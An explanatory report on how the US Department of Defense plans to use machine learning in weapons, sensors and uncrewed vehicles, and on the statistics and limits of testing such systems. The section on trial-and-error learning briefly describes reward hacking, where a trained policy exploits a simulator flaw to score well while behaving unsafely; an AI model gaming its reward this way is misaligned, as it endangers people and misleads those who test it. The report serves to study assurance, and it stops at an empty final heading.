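# Machine learning in US weapons, sensors and uncrewed vehicles, and the problem of assuring it

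## What does it mean to assure a machine-learning system?

In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to example data, or to the results of trial and error, instead of writing it as rules. The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War in official documents since late 2025, plans to use such software in surveillance, targeting advice, radar, electronic warfare, cruise missiles and uncrewed aircraft, ships and submarines. The learned component is usually one part of a larger system, such as the image classifier in a missile's seeker (the sensor that finds the target). Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system will do what it should in its intended use and will avoid unacceptable behaviour.

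Assuring a system therefore takes more than showing that it performs well. A missile that finds nine warships in ten may still be unacceptable if it sometimes turns towards a ferry, and evidence of how well it finds warships is little help in judging how often it will make that mistake. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly divides an operator's trust into three parts: whether the system dependably does its job well, whether it dependably refrains from undesirable actions, and whether the people paired with it will dependably use it correctly.

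### A written rule and a trained classifier

Suppose a program has to tell warships from merchant ships. An engineer could write the rule by hand: if a vessel broadcasts a civilian identification signal, travels below 22 knots and is more than 150 metres long, label it a merchant ship; otherwise label it a warship. This rule would label every fishing boat a warship, but anyone who reads it can see why. A tester knows which cases to test (ships at 21 and 23 knots, ships with the signal switched off), and an engineer who changes one line can work out beforehand which ships the change will affect.

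To build a trained classifier, engineers collect thousands of photographs of ships, and people label each one "warship" or "merchant". A photograph enters the program as a grid of numbers. The program is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers of its own, called parameters; computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down what a warship looks like. The finished classifier may respond to gun mounts and masts, to grey paint, or to the quays in the background if most of the warship photographs came from naval bases. Engineers usually cannot tell which by reading the parameters, because the parameters have no straightforward meaning in terms of ships.

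That contrast explains why the Department of Defense treats rule-based AI, which it calls procedural AI, as ordinary software. The category includes expert systems, which recommend courses of action through branching if-then logic. Testers can use standard methods on these programs and have no special difficulty inferring the behaviour of the wider system from that of a component. Rule-based programs are not necessarily simple or safe, and large ones have plenty of faults, but people wrote the procedure in terms that other people can follow, so testers have something to check the behaviour against. In machine learning, much of the procedure is instead derived from examples, and the software can be opaque and sensitive to small changes in its input, which limits what testing can prove.

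### Training data, test data and distribution shift

The ship classifier is a case of supervised learning, in which every example comes with its correct answer. Write x for a photograph, y for its label and θ for the whole set of parameters. The classifier is a function f(x; θ), and training looks for the θ that makes the average penalty over n examples as small as possible:

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

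Here L is the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. The training algorithm typically computes the penalty on some examples, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this a very large number of times. The quantity it tries to improve is the objective function, and it has no other guide to what a good answer is. If L charges the same for missing a warship as for mislabelling a merchant ship, training will weigh the two errors equally, whatever a commander would think of them. (Unsupervised learning, which finds groups or oddities in data without labels, plays a smaller part in what follows.)

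A low penalty on the training photographs does not show that a function will do well on new ones. A function with millions of parameters can fit the accidents of a particular collection, a fault known as overfitting. Developers therefore hold back some of the data, typically 10 to 30 per cent, as test data that play no part in training. They divide the rest into training data and "validation data", which they use to check progress and tune the learning process. An outside test organisation may keep a further set that the developers never use in training.

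The score on the test data also depends on what the testers count. Imagine 1,000 ships, of which 20 are warships. A useless program that labels every ship "merchant" is right 98 per cent of the time. A better one finds 18 of the 20 warships and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 merchant ships. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 94.9 per cent, so testers who looked only at accuracy would rank it below the useless program. Its recall, the share of warships it finds, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of its "warship" labels that are correct, is 18 out of 67, or about 27 per cent.

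If the same classifier is used in waters where 200 ships in every 1,000 are warships, and it still finds 90 per cent of them and flags 5 per cent of the merchant ships, it will flag 180 warships and 40 merchant ships. Its precision rises to 82 per cent, although its parameters have not changed. Moving it the other way would lower the figure just as sharply. This is a mild example of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. In worse cases the error rates also change, for example because of fog, an unfamiliar class of frigate or a different camera angle.

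*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study of the Department of the Air Force (DAF), treats it as "a certainty" that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. The Department of Defense calls the loss of performance that follows when conditions change "drift", and lists an adversary's response to US tactics among its causes. For example, a navy that suspects a seeker responds to gun mounts has every reason to cover them up, a problem that a civilian photo classifier seldom faces.

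### Learning by trial and error

Some tasks have no correct answer for each step. An uncrewed boat that must follow another vessel at a safe distance makes a long series of small choices about speed and heading, and only the outcome shows whether they were good. For such tasks engineers use reinforcement learning. They write a reward function that, for example, adds points for keeping within a kilometre and deducts them for a near collision. The software then tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The result is a policy, which specifies an action for each situation. One common goal is to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

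The weak point here is that the reward may not match what people want. Reward hacking occurs when training finds a policy that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward function or the simulator. For instance, if the simulator leaves out the other vessel's wake, the best-scoring policy may keep the boat at a range where a real hull would capsize. There is also no set of labelled examples to hold back for a test, because the data come from the trials themselves. Differences between the simulator and the sea harm the policy in the same way that unrepresentative photographs harm the ship classifier.

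In both kinds of learning, developers can freeze the parameters before the system enters service or let it keep learning during use. Freezing makes the evidence easier to handle, because the software in the field is the same software the testers examined. A model that keeps learning may behave differently a month later, and the old test results then need checking again.

### Learning and autonomy are different things

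The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. Machine learning is one way to achieve it, and engineers may choose others, so "autonomous" doesn't mean the same as "AI", though people often use the terms interchangeably.

The Harpoon anti-ship missile, which the US Navy has had since the 1970s, operates autonomously without machine learning. After launch it can fly to its target's expected position, switch on its radar and home in on a ship without further help, all by following procedures that engineers wrote. The ship classifier was produced by machine learning, but it has no autonomy when it runs on an analyst's computer, because it only labels pictures and the analyst decides what happens next.

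Many planned systems combine learned components with software that follows written rules. The Department of Defense gives the example of a driverless ground vehicle in which a learned component interprets the camera images, route-planning software follows complex written rules, and further software combines their outputs to decide when to brake and steer. Testers can examine each part alone, but they must then test the whole vehicle, because some failures appear only when the parts interact.

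Learning and autonomy make systems hard to assure for different reasons. DoD's February guidebook on AI excludes systems whose only AI is rule-based. Its September guidebook on autonomous systems includes complex rule-based software, because removing the operator creates difficulties however the software was built. An operator notices odd behaviour and corrects it. Without one, much of the responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

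DoD policy defines an "autonomous weapon system" more narrowly, as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon intended to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous", even if nobody steers it. A Harpoon fired at a ship that the crew has selected would normally count as semi-autonomous.

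### Three roles for a person

How much evidence a learned component needs depends heavily on what a person can do about its mistakes. DoD distinguishes three arrangements:

- **Human in the loop.** The system recommends and a person approves or rejects each action. An analyst who checks every ship that the classifier flags is in the loop.
- **Human on the loop.** The system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. A ship's defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles unless the crew stops it works this way.
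- **Human out of the loop.** The system acts without human input or oversight. For practical purposes this also covers cases where a supervisor exists but has no time, or no radio link, to intervene.

The classifier described earlier wrongly flags 49 merchant ships in 1,000. If an analyst checks its output, those mistakes may waste a few minutes. The same software, with the same test score, would put those 49 ships in danger if it were used in a weapon that attacks whatever it labels a warship.

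Putting a person in the loop does not solve the problem, though. People tend to consistently overestimate or underestimate automated systems, which is known as automation bias, and an analyst who has seen a hundred correct labels may approve the next one without looking hard. The evidence therefore has to cover the person and the software together. A system may also move between the three arrangements during a mission, such as acting alone in open water but needing approval near a port. The Department of Defense asks testers to examine those transitions, and also what happens when the system relies on a person to step in and nobody does.

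### The terms for evidence

Engineers check a system through verification and validation. In the September guidebook, verification assesses how well a system meets a specified requirement. Validation assesses whether it meets the users' operational need, in the most realistic environment that testers can achieve. A classifier whose specification demands 90 per cent recall on daylight photographs passes verification if it reaches that figure, but it still fails validation if the crews who will use it work mostly at night.

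The February guidebook applies both words to data as well. Verification of a dataset asks whether the data are correct, well formatted, sufficient and free of tampering; validation asks whether they suit the mission. A perfectly labelled set of photographs from the Baltic could pass the first check and fail the second for use in the South China Sea. (The "validation data" that developers use during training are a different thing, despite the name.)

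Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of testing. Contractors and government test organisations, such as the Air Force Test Center, do developmental testing while engineers are still designing the system. They look for faults, measure performance and risk, and check whether the system meets its technical requirements. In operational testing, representative military users operate the system under conditions as close as possible to combat, to find out whether it can accomplish its mission. Operational test agencies in the armed services, which are independent of the developers, run these tests, and the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees them.

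The Air Force has traditionally treated developmental and operational testing as separate phases. An aircraft was cleared for use if it passed its operational test and went back to developmental testing if it failed. The National Academies found that this division had worked well for most weapon systems for 70 years but fails for AI, because engineers must keep retraining and re-evaluating a model as conditions change.

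An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. It is needed because test results alone do not explain why a system should be accepted. The case breaks a top-level claim, such as "this missile will not select a merchant ship in the planned patrol area", into smaller claims that evidence can support. These might be that the classifier's false-alarm rate stays below a set figure on photographs its developers never saw, that those photographs represent the shipping in the area, and that the missile breaks off its attack when the classifier's confidence is low. Whoever writes the case must also look for "defeaters", facts that would undermine a claim. If every test photograph was taken in summer, for example, the claim that the photographs are representative fails for a winter patrol, even if the false-alarm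 rate on them is low.

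## Which defence systems are expected to use machine learning?

DoD is pursuing machine learning for most kinds of weapon and sensor, but the plans are at very different stages. By 2022, US forces were using software that picks objects out of surveillance video, the Navy was funding work on targeting for a cruise missile and a torpedo, and the Air Force had demonstrated a learned program once on a spy plane. That year's official list of examples includes no radars or jammers. DoD's aims have since become much broader, but they are poor evidence that any particular radar or submarine contains a learned component.

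### What former officials expected in 2020

In October 2020 WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm co-founded by Michèle Flournoy, published *Building Trust Through Testing*. Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, wrote it with Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Gabrielle Chefitz. They thought machine learning could fundamentally change how US forces fight. They expected it to help people make faster and better decisions on the battlefield, reduce the danger to soldiers by working alongside them, and analyse very large bodies of data. They also expected it to defend computer networks at machine speed and automate parts of maintenance and personnel management.

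These tasks carry very different risks. A wrong forecast that a pump is about to fail wastes an hour of a mechanic's time, while a missile error can kill people. A plan to "use AI" is therefore too vague to show how much evidence the software will need.

*Building Trust Through Testing* urges the Pentagon to adopt machine learning quickly, and argues that better testing would speed adoption because commanders won't use software they distrust. Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* records a $540,000 contract for the work, under the funder's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The paper is therefore good evidence of what well-connected former officials hoped and feared, but weaker evidence of what DoD had decided to buy. Concern about delay also came up at the paper's launch, hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging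 Technology (CSET). CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively on AI* quotes Jane Pinelis, then head of testing at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, on a fear inside DoD that testing could become a "bottleneck".

### What GAO found in 2022

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined what DoD was building. Its auditors spoke to officials from more than 20 DoD organisations. The report uses "AI" to mean machine learning unless otherwise noted, which makes its findings easier to interpret than most official statements on the subject.

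Most of the software for combat was still in development. Much of it was meant to recognise targets in surveillance data. Other software was meant to recommend actions to people on the battlefield, such as where to move troops or which weapon could best counter a threat. Some was meant to let uncrewed vehicles do more by themselves.

Project Maven, which the deputy secretary of defense started in April 2017, was one of the few systems already in operation. Its software searches video from surveillance aircraft for objects of interest. Maven led to other projects. The Army used its data in Scarlet Dragon, a target-recognition project that soldiers tested in live-fire drills every 90 days. In October 2021 they used Scarlet Dragon with Army, Air Force and Navy weapons to find and destroy targets. The Marine Corps was working to add Maven's algorithms to its own equipment.

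Smart Sensor, a Joint AI Center prototype, runs this kind of recognition on the uncrewed aircraft itself. The software searches the video for threats and immediately sends the relevant footage to analysts. The centre committed about $50 million to it in fiscal 2021.

The Navy was developing the Undersea Warfare Decision Support System to give crews a shared picture of the situation and help them plan missions. It was also investing in AI to improve targeting for the Naval Strike Missile, an anti-ship cruise missile, and for the Mark 48 torpedo. "Targeting" could mean choosing where on a hull to strike or telling a warship from a ferry, and showing that the AI works would take quite different evidence for each task.

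The Air Force's best-known example was Artuu, a program flown in December 2020 on a U-2, a crewed high-altitude spy plane. During a simulated strike, Artuu took over the search for enemy launchers. A small Air Force laboratory had built it in 35 days, and officials told GAO that it would need significantly more training before it could work in the real world. A learned system may therefore fly on a real aircraft very early in its development, so such a flight is weak evidence that the system is close to service.

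Staff in the Pentagon's research and engineering office told GAO that DoD was not using deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered networks of simple computing units. That seems inconsistent with Maven, because developers of image-recognition software had relied on such networks for most of a decade. GAO also cited an April 2021 Congressional Research Service finding that DoD had no lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory.

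### Why the armed forces want it

Some of the usual military arguments are really arguments for autonomy, and others are arguments for learning.

The need for speed is mostly a reason for autonomy rather than for machine learning. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that first appears on a ship's sensors 30 kilometres away will arrive in 100 seconds. GAO says AI-enabled machines could manoeuvre and change tactics faster than human operators can. But a computer running hand-written rules is also faster than a person, and defensive guns have used such rules for decades. Machine learning becomes attractive when the fast decision depends on something engineers can't easily describe in rules, such as the difference between a missile and a decoy.

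The volume of data is a stronger reason to use machine learning. Surveillance aircraft collect far more video than analysts can watch, and nobody has a workable written rule for recognising a truck from above in every kind of light. Electronic warfare has a similar need because enemy signals change. RAND, a research organisation that works for the Air Force, says adversaries are making their systems more complex and adaptable, and therefore harder for US aircraft to detect, identify, evade or counter. A list of known radar signals is of limited use against a radar that changes its signal, and software that generalises from earlier examples might work better.

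Software needs to run on the vehicle itself because DoD expects to fight where an enemy has cut off access to remote computers. A model that depends on a distant data centre could fail when a crew needs it most. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, asked for ways to let teams of drones or satellites react to unexpected situations without central communications or human control. A vehicle that loses its link needs some way to carry on or stop safely, although a simple mission may need only rules written by programmers, not machine learning.

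Machine learning could make a larger fleet affordable by reducing the number of operators each uncrewed boat needs. A navy that gives every boat its own remote operators must roughly double its operators when it doubles its boats. If one person can supervise ten boats, the navy can afford more of them and can accept losing some, especially as nobody is on board. Learned software offsets part of the saving because it needs labelled data, large amounts of computing for training, and people who keep checking it after it enters service.

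DSIAC (2022), a DoD information centre for weapons technology, listed more uses in a webinar on AI for weapons. These included perception, guidance and control, route planning, modelling an opponent's behaviour, and cognitive electronic warfare, in which learned software recognises unfamiliar signals or chooses responses during a mission. DSIAC's reasons for these uses included making weapons more lethal and more likely to survive. Those are reasonable design aims, but a weapon can become more lethal while its operators are less sure what it will hit.

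### The "AI-first" force of 2026

In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon promised to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components, from front to back" (quoted in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by the Arizona radio station KJZZ, 2026). In a speech at SpaceX the same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", meaning, roughly, AI that does not do quite what people want.

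Officials were more cautious a few years earlier, when staff at the Joint AI Center and the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon software office, warned GAO against rushing out a minimal working version of AI for combat. Commercial developers often release such a version early and improve it with customers' help. The staff thought this was risky for machine-learning software because it needs so much data and may behave unexpectedly once forces start to use it. A Joint AI Center official gave the example of a precision-strike model that fails during a conflict and causes an attack on a civilian.

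Hegseth's position changes how much risk DoD's leaders say they are willing to accept, without making the software more mature. That makes systems more likely to reach the field with gaps in the evidence, particularly if commanders treat delay as the larger danger.

In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command that will focus on developing autonomous weapons, including drones. This is firmer than a statement of ambition, because a command can have staff, a budget and a commander who answers for results. However, some of its weapons may rely largely on written rules, as the Harpoon missile does, rather than on machine learning. The command suggests that DoD wants more weapons with less human control, but it is weaker evidence that DoD has settled on learned software for each of them.

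### Why the project counts can't be compared

Two numbers are often used as proxies for the size of the whole effort. In February 2022, GAO reported 685 AI projects. In October 2026, it published a review of ten AI weapons and tools, which KJZZ described as among more than 300 that DoD was building with AI. At first sight, DoD appears to have dropped more than half of its projects.

The earlier figure comes from an April 2021 inventory, which officials compiled from unclassified budget documents for research and procurement. They left out classified projects. They also left out projects funded through operations and maintenance, because computers could not read those projects' budget documents. The trade publication C4ISRNET therefore wrote of "more than 685" projects. The total also included software with no combat role, and the documents often gave too little detail to separate it from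 the rest.

The Army had 232 of the projects, the Navy 215, the Air Force and Space Force together 80, the Marine Corps 33, and other parts of DoD the remaining 125. These figures can't show which service was doing most, because the inventory recorded neither the purpose nor the cost of each project. A small image classifier and a network meant to connect sensors and weapons across a theatre of war could each be a single entry.

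Research and development budgets funded 602 of the 685 projects, or 88 per cent, which fits officials' statements that most of the work was unfinished. GAO also compared the project titles with the names of DoD's 88 major weapon systems and found a clear link for 17, including the MQ-9 drone and the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle. That method probably missed some links, because the title of a classifier intended for several aircraft might not name any of them. A project with "MQ-9" in its title might also be for maintaining the aircraft rather than flying it or choosing targets.

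KJZZ does not explain how the figure of more than 300 was counted. The ten projects in GAO's review include tools that identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions, and some were still at an early stage. The count of more than 300 might leave out business software, finished work or small research efforts. Officials might also have changed what they count as one project. If five teams build five classifiers for one targeting system, an inventory could list five projects or one. Without the counting rule, the drop from 685 to more than 300 does not show whether machine learning in weapons has increased, decreased or stayed the same.

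### Why nobody has a reliable total for spending

For fiscal 2022, DoD asked Congress for $874 million to support AI directly, alongside $14.7 billion for science and technology programmes. Neither figure is the cost of military machine learning, which GAO found the department could not provide because AI is usually part of a larger programme and budget documents do not list it separately.

Spending on individual offices is easier to follow. The Joint AI Center's budget rose from $89 million in fiscal 2019 to $278 million in fiscal 2021, and the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 provided $250 million for Project Maven. But these sums leave out most of the work in the armed services.

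Budgets for whole vehicles, by contrast, overstate spending on machine learning. The price of an uncrewed ship includes its hull, engines and radios, and perhaps a small amount for a learned component. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts DoD's planned investment in its costliest weapon programmes at more than $2.4 trillion, a sum that covers submarines, satellites and a presidential aircraft. Headline figures for spending on "AI and autonomy" are therefore hard to interpret unless they specify whether they cover only the software or also the hardware that carries it.

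### Eight kinds of system

The table gives one example of each kind of system. Each date is when officials last stated the system's status publicly. "In acquisition, 2026" means that the programme has an entry in GAO's July 2026 assessment, which covers systems in development and some in production.

An asterisk means that this kind of system could use the learned function. The named programme is an example of such equipment, and its inclusion is not evidence that it contains a learned component.

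| System | What is learned | Named programme | Latest status | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Finding objects of interest in aerial video | Project Maven | In service by 2022 | In the loop: analysts use the results |
| Targeting advice | Recognising possible targets | Scarlet Dragon (Army) | In test: live-fire drills, 2021 | In the loop: soldiers decide whether to fire |
| Radar* | Telling types of object apart by their echoes | Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (Army) | In acquisition, 2026 | Crew supervises the missile battery |
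| Electronic warfare* | Recognising unfamiliar signals, choosing a jamming response | Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band (Navy) | In acquisition, 2026 | Aircrew operate the jammer |
| Cruise missiles | Improved targeting, details not public | Naval Strike Missile (Navy) | AI work under way, 2022; missile itself in service | Crew selects the target before launch |
| Uncrewed aircraft | Spotting threats in video on board | Smart Sensor (Joint AI Center) | Prototype, 2022 | In the loop: analysts assess the footage |
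| Surface vessels* | Recognising other vessels, planning a route around them | Medium Unmanned Surface Vehicle (Navy) | In acquisition, 2026 | Remote supervision while the radio link holds |
| Underwater vehicles* | Interpreting sonar, planning a route | Orca (Navy) | In acquisition, 2026 | Little contact while submerged |

The evidence is strongest for software that analyses images and has a person check the results, which is also where mistakes are easiest to catch. Further down the table, people generally have less opportunity to correct the software, and less is public about what it has learned. The order is only rough, because a targeting tool whose users approve its suggestions without much thought may be more dangerous than a survey submarine that gets lost.

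The asterisks are needed because companies and journalists use "AI" loosely. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) describes AI as already "revolutionizing" the field. That word could refer to a jammer in daily use, a laboratory demonstration or a company's plans. A brochure can also call a boat AI-powered if it avoids collisions by following hand-written navigation rules, and some definitions of AI do include such systems.

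A budget document or test report would confirm that a vehicle uses machine learning if it named a trained model, the task it performs and the data used to train it. If a supplier's description is the only evidence, the safest assumption is just that the vehicle is automated in some way.

### How firm are the plans?

A funded and scheduled programme may still arrive late or without its planned software. In July 2026 GAO found that DoD's major programmes took more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. DoD's faster route is supposed to take five years, but between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on it started with immature technology. These figures cover weapons of every kind, and learned components may do better or worse, but they are a good reason to doubt any promise that a new uncrewed ship will be ready soon.

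Installing a model in an older vehicle is difficult because the computer needs space and electrical power and adds weight. When the Air Force laboratory wanted to install AI on the U-2, the aircraft's programme office replied that there was no room for the processing equipment. Laboratory staff told GAO that they inspected the aircraft themselves and found an obsolete computing area they could use. Officials also said that weapons offices often offer training data that turn out to be unusable because they are raw and unlabelled.

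The software can change much faster than the equipment around it. Artuu took 35 days to build, while a major weapon takes more than a decade on average. A ship whose designers choose a model today may enter service with a successor that has different parameters and training data, though its official description may still be the same.

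## How much can testing prove about a learned system?

Successful trials can show that a system probably fails less often than a given rate. A few dozen are enough if that rate is fairly high, but the number needed rises quickly as the tolerable failure rate falls. The result applies in combat only if the trials resembled combat and the software hasn't changed since. These conditions are hard to meet for any weapon, and learned components make them harder to meet.

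### Counting failure-free trials

Suppose an uncrewed boat has to pass a fishing vessel without coming dangerously close. Each pass is a trial that either succeeds or fails. The boat's reliability, R, is the probability that any one trial succeeds. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ.

A boat with a reliability of 0.9 will get through five trials without a failure 59 per cent of the time, so five successes are weak evidence that it is any better than that. It will get through 22 trials less than 10 per cent of the time. In general, testers who want to claim reliability R with confidence C need enough trials that a system no better than R would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − C:

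Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up to a whole number. For 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence, ln(0.1)/ln(0.9) is 21.9, so the testers need 22 trials. Quality engineers call this the success run theorem, and Jose (2023) gives the same figure. For 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence they need 299.

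"Confidence" here describes the test procedure. If the boat's reliability were below 90 per cent, fewer than one in ten series of 22 trials would end without a failure. A series without a failure doesn't establish a 90 per cent probability that the boat is reliable, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

If the testers allow one failure, a poor boat can pass in two ways. It could have no failures, with probability Rⁿ, or exactly one failure in n trials, with probability n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹. The sum falls below 10 per cent at 38 trials. The testers should settle on 38 in advance, because if they plan 22 trials and continue to 38 only after seeing a failure, a boat with 90 per cent reliability has two chances to pass and will do so about 14 per cent of the time.

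| Reliability claimed | Trials at 90% confidence, no failures | Trials at 90% confidence, one failure | Trials at 95% confidence, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 38 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 77 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 388 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 3,889 | 2,995 |

Reliability and confidence percentages are easy to mix up. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), an Army Research Laboratory guide for statisticians, gives 29 trials with no failures, or 46 with one, as the requirement for showing 95 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence. Those numbers are correct for 90 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence. Showing 95 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, or 77 with one.

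Engineers sometimes settle for fewer trials when each one is expensive. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) mentions an argument that 14 runs may be enough for 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence. By the formula, 14 successes give only 77 per cent confidence, so the rest would have to come from other evidence.

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the tolerable failure rate, so cutting that rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials. A laboratory can run 2,995 photographs through a classifier in minutes, but a boat that makes four passes a day would need just over two years to do the same number.

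A short test can also reject good systems. A boat with 95 per cent reliability would fail the 22-trial test about two times in three. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to plan a test that limits the risks of both accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one. Its example is a system whose true failure rate is half the permitted rate. If the permitted rate is 10 per cent and the testers accept a 10 per cent risk of each error, this example needs about 180 trials by the standard approximation.

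### What has to be true of the trials

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, match the conditions of use, and all involve the same system.

Trials are not independent if the same conditions decide their results. Suppose the boat makes eleven passes on each of two days, and each day's light and sea decide whether all of that day's passes succeed. If all 22 passes succeed, the testers effectively have two successful trials, and their confidence that the boat is at least 90 per cent reliable is 19 per cent. Image data have the same problem, because testers learn little about other trawlers from a thousand consecutive frames of one.

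Using the example of a nuclear power plant's safety system, Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software that fails unacceptably often may still be very likely to pass a long test without failing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that this can happen when the software's surroundings supply a run of easy inputs. Surprisingly, a few early failures can help, because a mixture of failures and successes shows that the trials do not all succeed or fail together. It also helps if assessors have separate grounds for thinking that the software might contain no faults, which is conceivable for a short program that shuts down a reactor but not for a classifier already known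 to mislabel 5 per cent of merchant ships.

The next requirement is that the trials match the conditions of use. Reliability engineers describe those conditions with an operational profile, which *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) defines as a set of probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, one for each kind of situation. If the system fails with probability fᵢ in situation i, its overall failure rate is

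p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₖfₖ

Suppose the boat fails on 1 per cent of passes in clear air and 40 per cent in fog. On a test range that is foggy 1 per cent of the time, it fails on 1.4 per cent of passes and has a 73 per cent chance of completing 22 trials without a failure. On a patrol that is foggy 30 per cent of the time, it fails on 12.7 per cent of passes. This change in how often the boat meets fog is an example of distribution shift. More trials on the same range would make the testers more confident in the 1.4 per cent figure, which is wrong for the patrol.

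Test data seldom match the profile without adjustment. Developers often already have test cases, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out, but the mix of cases differs from the mix in use. The profile also changes. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews later worked out for themselves how to drop it on moving vehicles. An autonomous system has no crew to do that, so testers will have to do much of the work of showing that it can handle a new mission.

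An opponent makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions, so the weights in the profile no longer depend only on the weather or the shipping lanes. An enemy who discovers the boat's weakness can wait for fog, or make smoke, and push the failure rate towards 40 per cent. The failures will also come in clusters, because the enemy will repeat whatever works. Testers will struggle to find out what an enemy will do, because foreign militaries hide their plans and try to mislead US observers. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, therefore recommends testing how fast an adversary can find a way to exploit the system, compared with how fast US engineers can counter it.

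Finally, all the trials must use the same system. Retraining can change every parameter, including those behind behaviour that nobody meant to alter. The old model's 299 successes are then evidence about the new one only to the extent that testers can show the two behave alike. If a team retrained the boat's software every month and ran 299 new trials each time to support the same claim, it would run 3,588 trials a year.

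Modified hardware raises a similar problem. According to a British manual on defence equipment reliability from the Safety and Reliability Society, existing systems may need to be evaluated again when their use or environment changes. But an engineer who replaces a pump usually knows which other parts the change could affect.

Software that keeps learning in the field can change without its developers. DoD's September 2025 guidebook describes test results for such software as a snapshot, and gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross a ploughed field. Learning can also erase earlier training, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Training for rare situations, which for a military system may include combat, is most at risk because everyday use gives the software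 no practice in them. DoD says that few systems learn this way so far.

### Too many combinations to try

If ten factors affect the boat's behaviour, such as visibility, wave height, sun angle and the type of vessel it meets, and testers divide each factor into five levels, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Testing each one once, at one a minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years.

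DoD estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios. It lists temperature, humidity, cloud, wind, currents, vegetation, pedestrians, wildlife, radio traffic, threats and friendly forces, among other factors. Thirteen factors with five levels each give 1.2 billion combinations, and eighteen give 3.8 trillion.

If testers draw conditions at random from the true profile, 299 successes support the same claim whether there are a thousand combinations or a trillion, because the formula for trials does not include the number of combinations. But the claim covers only the overall failure rate. A combination that occurs once in a thousand passes has a 74 per cent chance of never coming up in 299 trials, so the boat could succeed in every trial and still fail whenever it meets that combination. This might be tolerable for a delivery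 robot, but an enemy who finds the combination can make it common.

Testers can search for such cases more systematically with combinatorial testing. In the simplest version, pairwise testing, they choose a set of trials in which every level of every factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, so the set must include 1,125 combinations. Each trial includes 45 of them, so 25 trials would be enough if no combination were repeated. With ten factors some repetition is unavoidable, but a few dozen trials will do, instead of 9.8 million. If fog alone confuses the boat, or fog together with a low sun, the set will include that condition at least once.

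A set of 50 trials may still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as fog, a low sun and a wooden hull. Ten factors with five levels each have 15,000 three-way combinations, and 50 trials can include at most 6,000 of them. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) reports that interactions among six or fewer factors are enough to trigger most software failures. This is encouraging, but covering every six-way combination takes at least 15,625 trials.

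Coverage also depends on whether testers have listed the right factors. A classifier may respond to the pattern of rust on a hull, which nobody thought to include. Even if the factors are right, a combination such as "fog, low sun, trawler" describes many images, and success on one doesn't show that the classifier will succeed on the rest. With 500 trials, testers can try 500 combinations once each or 50 combinations ten times each. Trying each combination once reveals little about how often the boat fails in any one of them, but repeating trials leaves more combinations untested.

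### Why testers can't fill in the gaps

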